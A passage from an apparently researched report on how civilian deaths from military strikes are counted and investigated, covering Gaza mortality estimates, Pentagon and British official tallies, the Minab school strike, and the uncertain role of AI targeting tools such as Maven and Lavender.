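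Because the sample includes only 393 violent deaths, a few interviews can change the estimate a lot. One of the ten teams recorded 100 of the deaths, and leaving out its interviews lowers the estimate to 64,100. The researchers kept them because the team had worked in heavily attacked areas and in shelters that gave priority to bereaved families, and because interviews with and without a supervisor gave similar results. Other problems push the estimate down. Nobody could report on a household with no surviving adult, and the researchers counted all of an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive. The total could rise by 7 to 27 per cent if death rates were higher in the areas that interviewers could not reach, and the confidence interval does not account for any of these problems.

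The survey and the capture-recapture study have different weaknesses and cover different periods, yet both suggest that the ministry missed between a third and two fifths of violent deaths. Since the survey did not use the ministry's lists, their agreement is good evidence that the official figures were too low rather than inflated.

Neither study separates civilians from fighters, but the survey allows a rough range for civilian deaths, using the same arithmetic that bounds the harm rate of AI-assisted strikes. Of the 75,200 violent deaths, 42,200 were women, children and people over 64, and the rest were men aged 18 to 64. The number of civilians killed would be 42,200 if all of those men and nobody else were fighters, and 75,200 if none of the dead were fighters. A few teenage fighters would lower the minimum slightly. The Israeli military's tally of dead fighters became public only through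 a leaked database.

### The Pentagon's yearly count

The United States is one of the few countries whose military publishes a count of the civilians it has killed. Section 1057 of the defence authorisation act for 2018 requires the Pentagon to report to Congress each year on civilian casualties from US operations in the previous year. The deadline is 1 May, according to Amnesty International, but the report for 2025 appeared only in August 2026, first through a leak to the press.

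The Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) explains how it counts deaths in its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*. A military team first checks whether any US operation took place near the time and place of the reported harm. If it finds none, it may recommend closing the case. Otherwise, people who had no part in the strike assess the evidence, and the department accepts the deaths if it considers civilian harm "more likely than not". The count covers only weapons that US forces operated, and it excludes civilians who, in the department's view, lost their protection by joining the fighting.

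For 2025, the department accepted 153 civilian deaths and 243 injuries. For 2024, it had accepted two deaths and two injuries, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. All the 2025 casualties came from three attacks in Yemen, during a seven-week bombing campaign against the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of the north. Airwars had referred all three attacks to the military.

Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) sets the official figures beside its own. The first attack, on 6 April, hit the home of a sheikh in the capital, Sanaa. The United States accepted five deaths, more than the three to four in Airwars' initial assessment, and Airwars' record now gives five as well. Eleven days later, strikes on the port of Ras Isa killed 80 civilians by the official count and at least 84 by Airwars'. The third attack hit a migrant detention centre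 in Saada on 28 April, and the United States accepted 68 deaths. (The official text gives 47 killed and 68 injured there, but the table and the total show that someone swapped the two numbers.)

The military and Airwars roughly agree about the attacks that the military has accepted, but they differ over the rest. Airwars documented at least 224 civilian deaths in 30 or more incidents over the whole campaign. The United States has accepted about two thirds of those deaths but only one in ten of the incidents. The gap may narrow, because the department was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen in February 2026.

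Other groups arrived at totals close to Airwars'. *Pentagon Admits To Committing Major Civilian Massacres in Yemen Last Year* (DeCamp, 2026) cites the Yemen Data Project's figure of at least 238 dead. Mwatana for Human Rights' *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026) found 213 dead in 46 US attacks, but it covers a longer period that began in December 2023, so its figure for the 2025 campaign alone may be lower. Groups that study the same attacks probably see some of the same local reports and videos, so their similar totals are weaker confirmation than if their sources were fully separate.

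The gap is much wider in older campaigns:

| Campaign | Civilian deaths the military accepts | Airwars' estimate | Official figure as a share of Airwars' minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen, spring 2025 | 153 | at least 224 | 68% |
| Somalia since 2007 | 5 | 91–167 | 5% |
| US-led coalition in Iraq and Syria, 2014–2021 | 1,417 | at least 8,300 | 17% |

The last row comes from Piper and Dyke. The table is not evidence that US recording has improved, because two very deadly attacks, on a port and a detention centre, account for 148 of the 153 accepted deaths in Yemen. An army can overlook a strike that kills two people in a village far more easily than one that kills 80 at a port.

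The official count also depends on outsiders. US Africa Command dealt with six reports of civilian harm in 2025, and all six came from civil society groups or public sources. In one reassessment, the command returned to a 2018 strike near El Burr in Somalia, in which it had already acknowledged killing a woman and a child. After civil society groups sent information, it reviewed the footage with new methods, conducted more interviews and accepted that the strike had also killed a teenage boy.

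### Britain's single civilian death

Britain's official count of civilian deaths in the war against Islamic State is much lower still. Over eight years, British aircraft dropped more than 4,300 munitions in Iraq and Syria. Airwars (2023) reports that, according to the Ministry of Defence, these strikes killed more than 4,000 fighters and one civilian. Gavin Williamson, then defence secretary, told parliament in 2018 that a motorbike had crossed into the strike area "at the last moment" on 26 March that year.

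Airwars and *The Guardian* tried to verify that one death but could not. The US-led coalition's casualty unit had reviewed the strike and concluded that it harmed no civilians. Britain's log of air strikes that killed fighters listed none for that day, and Syrian groups that record casualties knew of no civilian killed by an air strike in the region. The two organisations also linked British aircraft to strikes in which the coalition had accepted killing 32 civilians. The ministry has rejected dozens of other allegations, including three in which the coalition concluded that civilians had died. The official count may therefore omit many civilian deaths, and the one death it includes may not have happened.

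In 2021 Joe Dyke of Airwars requested the location of the strike and the documents explaining why the ministry considered the victim a civilian. The ministry refused, citing defence and relations with allies, and ICO (2022), a decision by Britain's information regulator, upheld the refusal. Yet the United States had released 1,300 documents of the same type to a *New York Times* journalist, and the Netherlands published the coordinates of more than 600 of its air strikes. Britain may have made promises to its allies that prevent it from doing the same, but the other releases make it harder to believe that such records must always stay secret.

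At the appeal, an official from the department responsible for overseeing the strikes told the tribunal that he did not know what standard of proof the military used to decide whether it had killed a civilian, according to the London Review of Books' *Benefit of the doubt*. The tribunal ruled for the ministry, but its judges found that having no published procedure could "undermine public confidence", according to Airwars' *Secrecy around UK military civilian harm 'risks undermining public confidence'*. Airwars also reports that a review the ministry received in November 2025, and published only in summary, concluded that Britain has no unified policy on preventing and responding to civilian harm.

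### The military's objections

Armies have three main complaints about outside counts. The first is that local sources often live under enemy control. Hamas runs Gaza's health ministry, and the Houthis govern the places where most of the Yemen strikes landed. Either could invent deaths or stop people from reporting that a victim was a fighter. The Department of War says its assessors consider the risk of deliberate disinformation.

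Outsiders can test such sources, though the worry about them is reasonable. Gaza's ministry publishes names, ages, sexes and identity numbers. Spagat told DW that these details make its list easy to verify. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* reports that recent studies found no evidence of systematic over-reporting by the ministry. According to Daily Sabah's *Study puts Gaza death toll over 75,000, challenges inflation claims*, a senior Israeli officer told reporters that the ministry's figures were broadly accurate, although the army said that this did not reflect official data. The Pentagon accepted more deaths in Sanaa than Airwars had first found from local sources. However, a list of real names does not show who killed each person or whether that person was fighting.

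The second complaint is that outsiders count fighters as civilians. They surely do at times, since a family may have reasons to hide a son's membership of an armed group. Airwars has a grade for incidents in which the dead turn out to be fighters, but its researchers can use it only if a source reveals this. Armies make the opposite error, and their definitions can produce it even when nobody disputes the facts. In 2025, US forces attacked small boats that they said carried "narco-terrorists". Everyone agrees that people died in the boats, but there is disagreement over whether they were civilians. The section 1057 report lists no civilian deaths from these attacks, and government officials called it "sickening" and a "joke", according to *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026).

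The third complaint is that armies have drone footage, intercepted calls and strike plans that outsiders never see. This is a strong argument about who carried out an attack, but a weaker one about how many people died. A force knows where its own aircraft were, so it can rule out incidents it did not cause, while Airwars may have to infer the attacker from the type of damage or a spokesman's statement. But a camera above a house does not show how many people are inside. For the three Yemen attacks that it accepted, the department relied on intelligence, imagery and public sources. It interviewed no witnesses and visited no sites because the areas were contested.

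Better information also helps only if someone looks at it. Responsible Statecraft (2022) analyzed 70 coalition assessments of alleged civilian harm in which Airwars had been involved. Only seven got past the first stage, a checklist on which one "no" was enough to reject the allegation. In at least 18 cases, the coalition rejected the allegation before Airwars replied. An army that wants its secret intelligence to outweigh a public count should at least show that it used that intelligence.

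### What a count can say about AI

A count of the dead measures harm, but a rate of harm also requires a measure of exposure, such as the number of strikes, and armies define a strike in their own way. Airwars' *Methodology* explains that for the coalition in Iraq and Syria, one strike could mean a single bomb on a single vehicle or dozens of bombs on a group of buildings. The rate also depends heavily on whose count of harm is used. US forces carried out more than 1,000 strikes in the Yemen campaign. The Pentagon accepts three incidents of civilian harm, which implies that about 3 strikes in 1,000 harmed civilians. Airwars counts 30 or more, which makes the rate about ten times higher. Both rates are rough because one incident can involve several strikes, as the attack on Ras Isa did.

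An incomplete count can still measure change if it includes the same share of deaths each time. If recorders find 60 per cent of deaths both before and after an army adopts a new system, a 40 per cent fall in deaths will appear as a 40 per cent fall in the count. But if 100 civilians die in each of two years, and recorders find 60 in the first year and 30 in the second because the phone network has collapsed, the count will halve even though the same number of people died. Official counts can be misleading in the same way when an army spends less on looking for harm, and Airwars reports that the Trump administration has cut funding for civilian-protection roles.

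A very low official count also makes it hard to tell whether an AI system reduces harm. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) connects Britain's plans for AI targeting with its failure to record civilian harm. If Britain's official record of its last air war is a single civilian death, an AI system can show almost no improvement on it. The ministry could be unable to prove that a new system spares many civilians, and could fail to notice if the system kills more.

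For most campaigns, outsiders have a fairly good idea of how many people died but almost no idea which deaths involved AI, and this is the largest gap in the counts. The table in the section 1057 report has columns for the date, place and type of each operation and for the injured and killed, but none for the software that helped to choose the target. Witnesses cannot tell whether AI was involved either, because a bomb does the same damage whether an analyst or an algorithm first picked out the building. Airwars' total for Somalia covers strikes both before and after Project Maven began, and Shabibi could compare the two periods only by using the incident dates.

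## Investigating single strikes from public material

Casualty recorders reduce an attack to a date, a place and a range of deaths. Open-source investigators may spend months on one attack, using videos, satellite images, official statements and local reports to establish how it happened. They can often identify the building hit, the weapon used and who fired it. Finding out whether an AI system helped choose the target is much harder.

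### Reconstructing the Minab school strike

On Saturday 28 February 2026, the first morning of the Iran war, an air strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Foreign investigators could not visit, and Iran had shut down the internet. Human Rights Watch (2026) published its findings a week later, though its researchers had not been able to speak safely to any witnesses. They worked from 14 videos and photographs of the aftermath, four more from funerals, and about 40 satellite images from the past 25 years.

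To confirm where someone filmed a video, investigators look for features that also appear on a satellite image, such as a road junction or the outline of a roof. One video from Minab shows brightly painted walls and the white lines of a football pitch, and satellite images show a pitch in the school's yard.

The attack happened between 10:23, when a satellite image showed the school intact, and 11:47, when the first video of the aftermath appeared online. Iranian officials gave the time as 10:45, which is within that window. Shadows in a video can narrow such a window, because their length and direction depend on the time of day.

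Human Rights Watch concluded from the damage that the attackers had used accurate guided weapons against individual buildings. It found that munitions had directly struck at least eight structures in and around the neighbouring naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's ideological armed force. Several of the structures had small round holes in the roof where a munition had entered. One missile that loses its guidance could hit a school by accident, but a group of stray missiles would not land on one building after another. Other investigators counted between five and 13 buildings hit, and nobody outside the military knows how many munitions hit the school.

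Older satellite images showed how a school came to stand beside a naval base. In 2013 the building was inside the base's perimeter. Between February and September 2016, a new wall cut it off from the rest of the base, a separate street entrance without a guard post appeared, and two nearby watchtowers came down. By August 2017 the yard had a football pitch. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* (2026) adds images from two school days between 2023 and 2025 that show people standing outside the entrances.

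Investigators tried to identify the attacker from the weapon. On 8 March, an Iranian state news agency published a video of a missile hitting the naval base. Amnesty International recognised a Tomahawk cruise missile from its wings and large square fins, and the research group Bellingcat authenticated the video, according to ProPublica. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. But the missile in the video did not hit the school. Iranian state television also showed Tomahawk fragments that it said came from the school, but Amnesty International could not confirm this.

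The case against the United States therefore rested on inference. The school was 74 metres from the nearest building hit on the base, and the damage looked like part of the same attack. General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, had confirmed that the navy fired Tomahawks in southern Iran that day, and he showed reporters a map of strikes that included Minab. Israel said it knew of no Israeli strikes in the area. President Trump blamed Iran. On 11 March, the *New York Times* reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible, as outsiders had inferred.

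A Minab resident told Amnesty International that so many children were still in the building because, although staff began phoning parents at about 10:00, families from the surrounding villages needed time to arrive. That account is second-hand, and relatives who talked to outsiders risked punishment. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) checked families' stories against lists of the dead and other groups' timelines. It also reports that Airwars identified 157 victims by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under, and put the death toll at 157 to 168. Iranian state media had reported 168 deaths, which was about right even though the government used the dead children for propaganda.

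Investigators also have to preserve what they find, because platforms delete violent videos and users close their accounts. The Berkeley Protocol, a set of guidelines from the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, explains how to do this to a standard that a court might accept. Investigators save the file with its web address and time of capture, and log everyone who handles it. They also calculate a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash proves that nobody has altered the copy since its capture, but not that the original was genuine. Trump suggested, without offering evidence, that images of the missile fragments could be "AI generated". Agreement between independent sources, such as a satellite company and people filming from different streets, is the best answer to that kind of doubt.

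### What the official inquiry has found

Public material could not show why the US military attacked a building that had visibly been a school for years. The Pentagon had not published its findings by July 2026, so explanations come mainly from anonymous officials. In WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*, a person familiar with the preliminary findings said that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, took the coordinates from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied.

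The US military had the correct information. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded the change in a digital tool, but nobody had linked that tool to the official target database, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A US official told Associated Press that the people who prepared the target did not know it was a school.

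The Decoder reports that the imagery used for the target was also seven years old. The wall dates from 2016 and the football pitch from 2017 at the latest, so images from 2019 would already have shown both. Newer images alone might not have saved the school if nobody compared them with older ones and corrected the label. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* similarly argues that reviewers who relied on old data and made no such comparison had few grounds for questioning the site's military label.

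Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* gives a less forgiving account. Sources told CNN that the databases carried warnings about severely outdated intelligence on possible targets in Iran, and that senior commanders bypassed those warnings for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets. The two accounts are compatible, because a general warning would have given commanders a reason to check without telling them which building was a school. Whether commanders ignored a warning matters legally, because an attack is a war crime only if someone acted deliberately or recklessly, and ignoring a warning is closer to recklessness than relying on a faulty database.

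A general from outside Central Command submitted a report on the strike in April, and Central Command was still holding it in early July. Cohen's sources also said that nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay reflected failures going back years. In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school strike and a second deadly US strike may have been war crimes (Yeung, 2026, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*).

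### Why AI's role at Minab is unsettled

To link a strike to an AI system, investigators need evidence from outside the bomb site. A contract can show that an army bought a system, as the Pentagon's redacted notice about Maven did. An official's statement can connect the system to a particular campaign or night. Connecting it to a single target usually takes an insider's account, which may appear in a book or news report years later.

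For the Iran war, the first two links are firm. Klare reports that senior US officials confirmed the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The third link is missing, and accounts of it conflict. Officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they called "human error in wartime". But Klare summarizes Central Command's preliminary assessment as finding that the school was on an AI-generated target list that people had not properly supervised. Klare calls AI's role unclear.

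At least four versions of events are possible, and the military's own records could distinguish them:

| What the software may have done | Records that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because officers took the building from an older target plan | The date and origin of the target's entry |
| Copied the old military label onto a new list and ranked the building | The database entry and the ranking |
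| Scanned recent images and failed to recognise a school | The software's output for those images |
| Produced targets faster than officers could check them | The time that officers spent on each approval |

Some evidence supports the first version. General Caine said that the United States had spent months, and in some cases years, planning against this set of targets, and a building on a known naval base could have been in those plans long before Maven. The second version fits most of the other reported facts, since Maven supported almost all US strikes in the war and the wrong label came from a database. If the second is right, officials could call the strike a human error and critics could call it an AI failure while agreeing on what happened.

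The law researcher Natali Gbele argues in *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that the phrase "human error" hides the software's influence. Officers choose a target at the end of a long chain of collection, analysis and classification. If software in the middle of the chain spreads an outdated label, the officer at the end sees a classification that looks certain and may trust it too much. This is plausible, but Gbele does not show that it happened at Minab, and people also spread outdated labels without software.

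The same facts can support an argument for more AI. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that an automated check against services such as Google Maps could flag doubtful targets for a person to review. Palantir's tool for finding schools near a proposed target might have done this if it searched a source that listed the building as a school. Minab is therefore weak evidence about whether AI makes strikes safer, but much better evidence that the military's target data were unreliable, which is a problem for any software that relies on them.

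### Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi and Central Command's two answers

In an earlier case, an official did connect AI to particular strikes. On the night of 2–3 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a deadly drone attack on an American base in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that machine-learning algorithms from Project Maven had helped find the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she told Bloomberg. Her statement was the first of its kind in public about individual US strikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

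One of the missiles or bombs that night hit a parked car in Iraq, killing Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing a few metres away. His family took two days to gather his remains, which his brother Anmar identified. In a review released in 2025, the Pentagon accepted one civilian casualty from the night's strikes, although local reports had put civilian deaths as high as three. Airwars identified the victim as al-Rawi. His family received a condolence letter from the US military, dated 29 January 2025, with no explanation of the strike.

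Together, Moore's statement and the accepted death suggested that al-Rawi was the first civilian any military had admitted killing in an AI-assisted strike. In 2026, Airwars and *The Independent* asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson first replied that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described.

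The first answer is weaker than it sounds, because finding no indication of AI means very little if the investigation never looked for it. The military's assessments of civilian harm are mainly meant to determine whether civilians were harmed. Airwars has read hundreds of them and found none that examined the technology used to select the target.

The second answer is harder to understand, because the Pentagon had itself accepted that the death resulted from that night's strikes, and it is unclear what other operation the attack could have belonged to. It would be reasonable to doubt whether algorithms had helped find this particular target, since Moore did not say that they had found every one. If they had helped with 60 of the 85, for example, and nothing else distinguished this strike, the chance that they had helped with it would be about 70 per cent.

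Even proof that Maven found the car would not show that Maven caused the death. The software might have picked out the right car, and the person who approved the strike might have failed to notice a man beside it, which would make his death collateral damage. Or the software might have mistaken an ordinary car for a military one, which would be misidentification. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in desert terrain like western Iraq's. That makes misidentification credible, but a general accuracy figure cannot establish whether it happened in this strike.

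### When nobody records which strikes used AI

"No way of knowing" may mean only that a press officer could not look it up. Maven's operators choose targets and weapons in one program, which could log each step, so the information may exist in files that casualty investigators do not consult. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies the military with satellite intelligence, already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products. The military would need to copy that notice into the file for each strike.

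If no such record exists, the military cannot compare AI-assisted strikes with others, and neither can anyone else. Outsiders have to sort strikes by something they can observe, such as the campaign or the date, and this hides part of any difference. Suppose that 5 per cent of AI-assisted strikes harm civilians, compared with 10 per cent of unaided ones. Researchers compare a recent campaign, in which 60 per cent of strikes used AI, with an older one in which 20 per cent did. The harm rates they see are

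recent campaign: 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 10% = 7%

older campaign: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 10% = 9%

The real difference between the two kinds of strike is 5 percentage points, but the researchers see only 2. In general, if s₁ and s₂ are the shares of AI-assisted strikes in the two campaigns, and a and u are the harm rates of aided and unaided strikes,

observed difference = (s₁ − s₂) × (a − u).

The researchers would need about six times as many strikes to distinguish a 2-point difference from chance as they would for a 5-point difference. They cannot correct for the problem without knowing the shares. The distortion works in both directions, so a missing record hides both harm AI has caused and harm it has prevented. The formula also assumes that the campaigns differ only in their use of AI, which is rarely true.

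A useful record in each strike file would state what the software contributed, whether an analyst had already found the target, and who checked the result. Recording only whether the software was used would not be enough for a war like the one in Iran, where the answer would be yes for almost every strike. The details could stay classified and still be available to the military's own casualty investigators, who could then answer the question Airwars asked.

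### The vehicle that people had missed at Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, a village in north-western Syria. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old farm worker named Barakat was going home from an olive press with two friends. US helicopters attacked their vehicle. The attack killed his friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

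Most of the US surveillance aircraft and sensors were watching the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's computer vision detected the men's vehicle, which the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. The public learned of Maven's part in the raid only years later.

If this account is right, AI's contribution is clearer here than at Minab or in al-Rawi's case. Without the detection, the men might have driven past unnoticed. The software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, so a test of Maven's accuracy would have counted the detection as a success. The failure came when people decided that the vehicle was a threat.

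Software that detects more can warn an operator about a family near a target, but it can also bring more people to the attention of a force that is ready to shoot. Most arguments that AI will spare civilians omit this second possibility. The military can fairly reply that an unnoticed vehicle near a raid could carry fighters, and that detecting it might save soldiers' lives. Whether better detection reduces harm depends on how carefully people check what the software finds.

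The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. In the official record, one of the earliest known attacks involving Maven therefore harmed no civilians, and any comparison based on official figures would count it in the software's favour. Shabibi's account of Maven's role also needs confirmation, which the military could provide by releasing the second review.

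### What a single case can prove

One well-documented case is enough to disprove a claim that an army harmed no civilians. It can also correct a false account of who was responsible, as the work on Minab did within two weeks. Investigators need less cooperation to document a single strike than to gather almost any other evidence about secret systems. But they depend on luck, because an attack at night in a village without phones may leave no video.

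Investigating a single strike can also reveal a mechanism that a count would miss. A death toll from Minab would not have led anyone to a note in an unconnected database. Now that the failure is known, inspectors can look for others like it. The Decoder reports that target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. An auditor with access could estimate the risk by checking a random sample of targets for outdated labels.

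Investigators cannot use these cases to estimate how often strikes harm civilians. They choose strikes because many people died, because someone filmed the aftermath or because a family was willing to talk. They could find three appalling cases whether an army harms civilians in 1% of its strikes or 10%. Detailed work on one of the more than 13,000 targets in Iran reveals almost nothing about the rest.

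Studying only strikes that happened also biases the evidence against AI systems that work well. If software had recognised the school in Minab and an officer had cancelled the strike, nobody outside the military would have known, because there would have been no crater or video to examine. Only the deployer has records of cancelled strikes, and it has good reason to publish successful examples if it can do so safely. Those examples would need the same scrutiny as the failures, starting with whether an officer would have spotted the school without the software.

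## Leaked records and insiders' testimony

Insiders sometimes make a deployer's records public by giving them to journalists. A leak can contain figures that no outside researcher could collect, such as an army's private count of the fighters it has killed. Insiders can also describe how officers use a system in practice, which may differ from the written rules. Readers have to judge whether the material is genuine and what the source left out.

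### Israel's list of dead fighters

The independent estimates of deaths in Gaza do not separate civilians from fighters. In August 2025, +972 Magazine, its Hebrew-language sister site Local Call and the *Guardian* published totals from a classified Israeli database that can help separate them. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* describes a list of 47,653 people whom military intelligence considered active in the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. As of May 2025, the database recorded 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as "probably dead", a total of 8,900. Gaza's health ministry had by then counted about 53,000 deaths, including both civilians and fighters.

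The journalists treated everyone else who had died as a civilian:

(53,000 − 8,900) / 53,000 = 83%

Counting only the certain fighter deaths puts the civilian share at (53,000 − 7,330) / 53,000, or 86 per cent. The lower figure means about five dead civilians for each dead fighter. Israeli officials had claimed far fewer civilian deaths per fighter. In December 2023 an army spokesperson, Jonathan Conricus, told CNN that Israel had killed two civilians per fighter and called this "tremendously positive". Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said in May 2024 that the ratio was closer to one to one.

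Israel's public totals of dead fighters had been erratic. The army announced 17,000 in August 2024 and 14,000 two months later. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that some of the higher figures probably came from an older database kept by the army's Southern Command, which had no names and relied largely on field officers' reports. One source said that if he had believed the brigade he accompanied, he would have concluded that the army had killed "200 percent of Hamas operatives in the area".

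### How many fighters would have to be missing

The main objection to the calculation is that a list of dead fighters known by name is not a complete count of dead fighters. If x fighters died without appearing on the list, and T is the total number of deaths, then

civilian share = 1 − (8,900 + x)/T.

If two civilians died for every fighter, about 17,700 of the 53,000 dead would be fighters, and 8,800 of them would have to be missing from the list. If one civilian died for every fighter, 26,500 of the dead would be fighters, with 17,600 missing from the list.

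The database certainly omits some fighters. +972 Magazine's own sources said that it leaves out members whom the army killed but could not name, and people who fought without belonging to either group. It may also omit recent recruits, since it draws on internal documents that the army captured from the two groups. American intelligence estimated that Hamas recruited 15,000 people during the war. If none of them were on the list and they died at the same rate as listed members, about 19 per cent, that adds 2,800 dead fighters and lowers the civilian share to 78 per cent. Recruits alone could account for the missing 8,800 only if almost 60 per cent of them had died. Inexperienced fighters may well die more often, but a death rate three times as high is a large assumption.

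Other errors push the civilian share up. Middle East Eye's *Israeli military's own data suggests 83 percent of Gaza killings* (2025) points out that Israeli intelligence may have listed police officers and administrators with alleged links to Hamas, whom international law treats as civilians. The ministry's total is also too low, by about a third according to the household survey. The table shows how the result depends on both unknowns:

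| Dead fighters missing from the list | Civilian share if 53,000 people died | Civilian share if 80,000 people died |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 89% |
| 2,800 | 78% | 85% |
| 8,800 | 67% | 78% |
| 17,600 | 50% | 67% |

The two unknowns may be linked, because a fighter buried in a tunnel could be missing from both the ministry's count and the army's list.

The headline's "at least 83%" is too strong, because a moderate number of unlisted fighters would bring the civilian share down into the seventies. The official ratios are harder to defend. For two civilians to have died for each fighter, the army must have missed roughly as many dead fighters as it found, unless the ministry's total was too high. A ratio of one to one is also hard to reconcile with the household survey, in which men aged 18 to 64 made up fewer than half of the violent deaths.

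The army has given two answers. At the end of July 2025 it told +972 Magazine and Local Call that its count was "a complex intelligence process", without disputing the figures. Three weeks later, when the *Guardian* asked about the same data, it said it wished to "rephrase" its response and called the figures incorrect. It did not say which figures were wrong or provide others. The second answer might be literally true just because the database had changed since May, but if the army had a better number, it had good reason to publish it to rebut a public accusation.

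None of this evidence measures the effect of AI. The 83 per cent figure covers the whole war up to May 2025, including people shot by ground troops and people killed in strikes that no software helped to plan, so it is not the harm rate of AI-selected targets. It also comes without a figure for comparison.

The intelligence source who had accompanied the brigade also said that people "are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". If an army tests its own targeting software against labels assigned this way, almost any man the software marks will count as a correct identification once a strike has killed him.

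### Officers' accounts of Lavender and the Gospel

Most of what the public knows about Israel's targeting software comes from intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. The journalist Yuval Abraham published their accounts in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, and the AI Incident Database reproduces his investigation in *'Lavender' and 'The Gospel' AI Systems Reportedly Used in Gaza Targeting Operations*. Lavender assesses people, while The Gospel proposes locations to attack. According to RUSI, a London defence think tank, The Gospel's output reportedly includes the likely number of civilian casualties at each location.

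The officers said that the Lavender program gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants, and that its list of potential targets at one point reached 37,000 people (Fortune, 2024). They also said the army knew the program was only 90 per cent accurate. One source said he usually spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the person was male, and that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" (Longreads, 2024).

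At that pace, one officer could go through all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. If 90 per cent accuracy means that nine in ten people on the list were militants, about 3,700 were not. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, so this is not a number of deaths. It also does not show that Lavender was worse than the method it replaced, because the officers gave no error rate for analysts working without it. The 90 per cent figure may be too high, because the data used to train the program included some civil defence workers, and a test that used the same labels would have counted such workers as correct identifications.

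The Israeli army, or IDF, disputed much of this in a reply to the *Guardian*. It said that Lavender was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and not a list of people the army had approved for attack. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that for every strike, commanders weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage and planners choose the munition with the surroundings in mind. The IDF (2024) says on its web page about the two tools, updated in October 2026, that it develops its intelligence methods to make military activity "more precise and effective".

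The army has also claimed outright that the tools reduce harm. In a *Washington Post* article that the NZ Herald republished, it said that, "if anything", they had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". This implies a comparison with the same process without the tools, but the claim comes without a count of civilian harm, a number of strikes or an error rate for either method.

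Parts of the two accounts are compatible. A directive can require an independent check while an officer under pressure spends 20 seconds on it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The main conflict is over whether Lavender predicts who is a militant, and a single screen showing a person's score would do much to settle it. The system's logs may also record the time spent on each approval. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that outsiders cannot fully check +972 Magazine's reporting without access to the systems, but concludes from the available evidence that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

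Even if the testimony is entirely true, it is hard to tell how much harm the software caused. +972 Magazine reported that after 7 October 2023 the army allowed officers to kill up to 20 civilians in a strike on a junior operative, and more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. The army replied that it makes no such blanket assessments. If the rule existed, it is a serious confounder, because it would have raised civilian deaths even without AI. The rule and the software would also have reinforced each other, since permission to kill civilians alongside junior operatives leads to more deaths when a program lists thousands of those operatives as targets. Sylvia (2025) argues that the software's effect also depends on the score an army requires before attacking, since a high threshold could reduce misidentification and a low one could make a campaign close to indiscriminate.

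Outsiders cannot separate these effects by sorting strikes according to the tools' role in each one. Human Rights Watch (2024) found it impossible to document when and where the Israeli military used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

### Facebook's two figures for hate speech

A deployer can publish a correct figure that gives the wrong impression, as an older leak from Facebook (now Meta) shows. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager there, gave a large collection of internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal* and to American authorities. Facebook was then telling the public that, of the hate speech it removed, its technology found over 97 per cent before any user reported it. In the leaked documents, Facebook's staff estimated that its automated systems removed posts accounting for only 3 to 5 per cent of the views of hate speech on the platform.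 An engineer had estimated 2 per cent in 2019.

Both figures could be true because they have different denominators. Suppose users publish 100,000 hateful posts, all with the same number of views, and Facebook removes 4,000 of them. If software found 3,880 of those first and users reported the other 120, then

share of removed posts found by software = 3,880 / 4,000 = 97%

share of all hateful posts removed by software = 3,880 / 100,000 = 3.9%.

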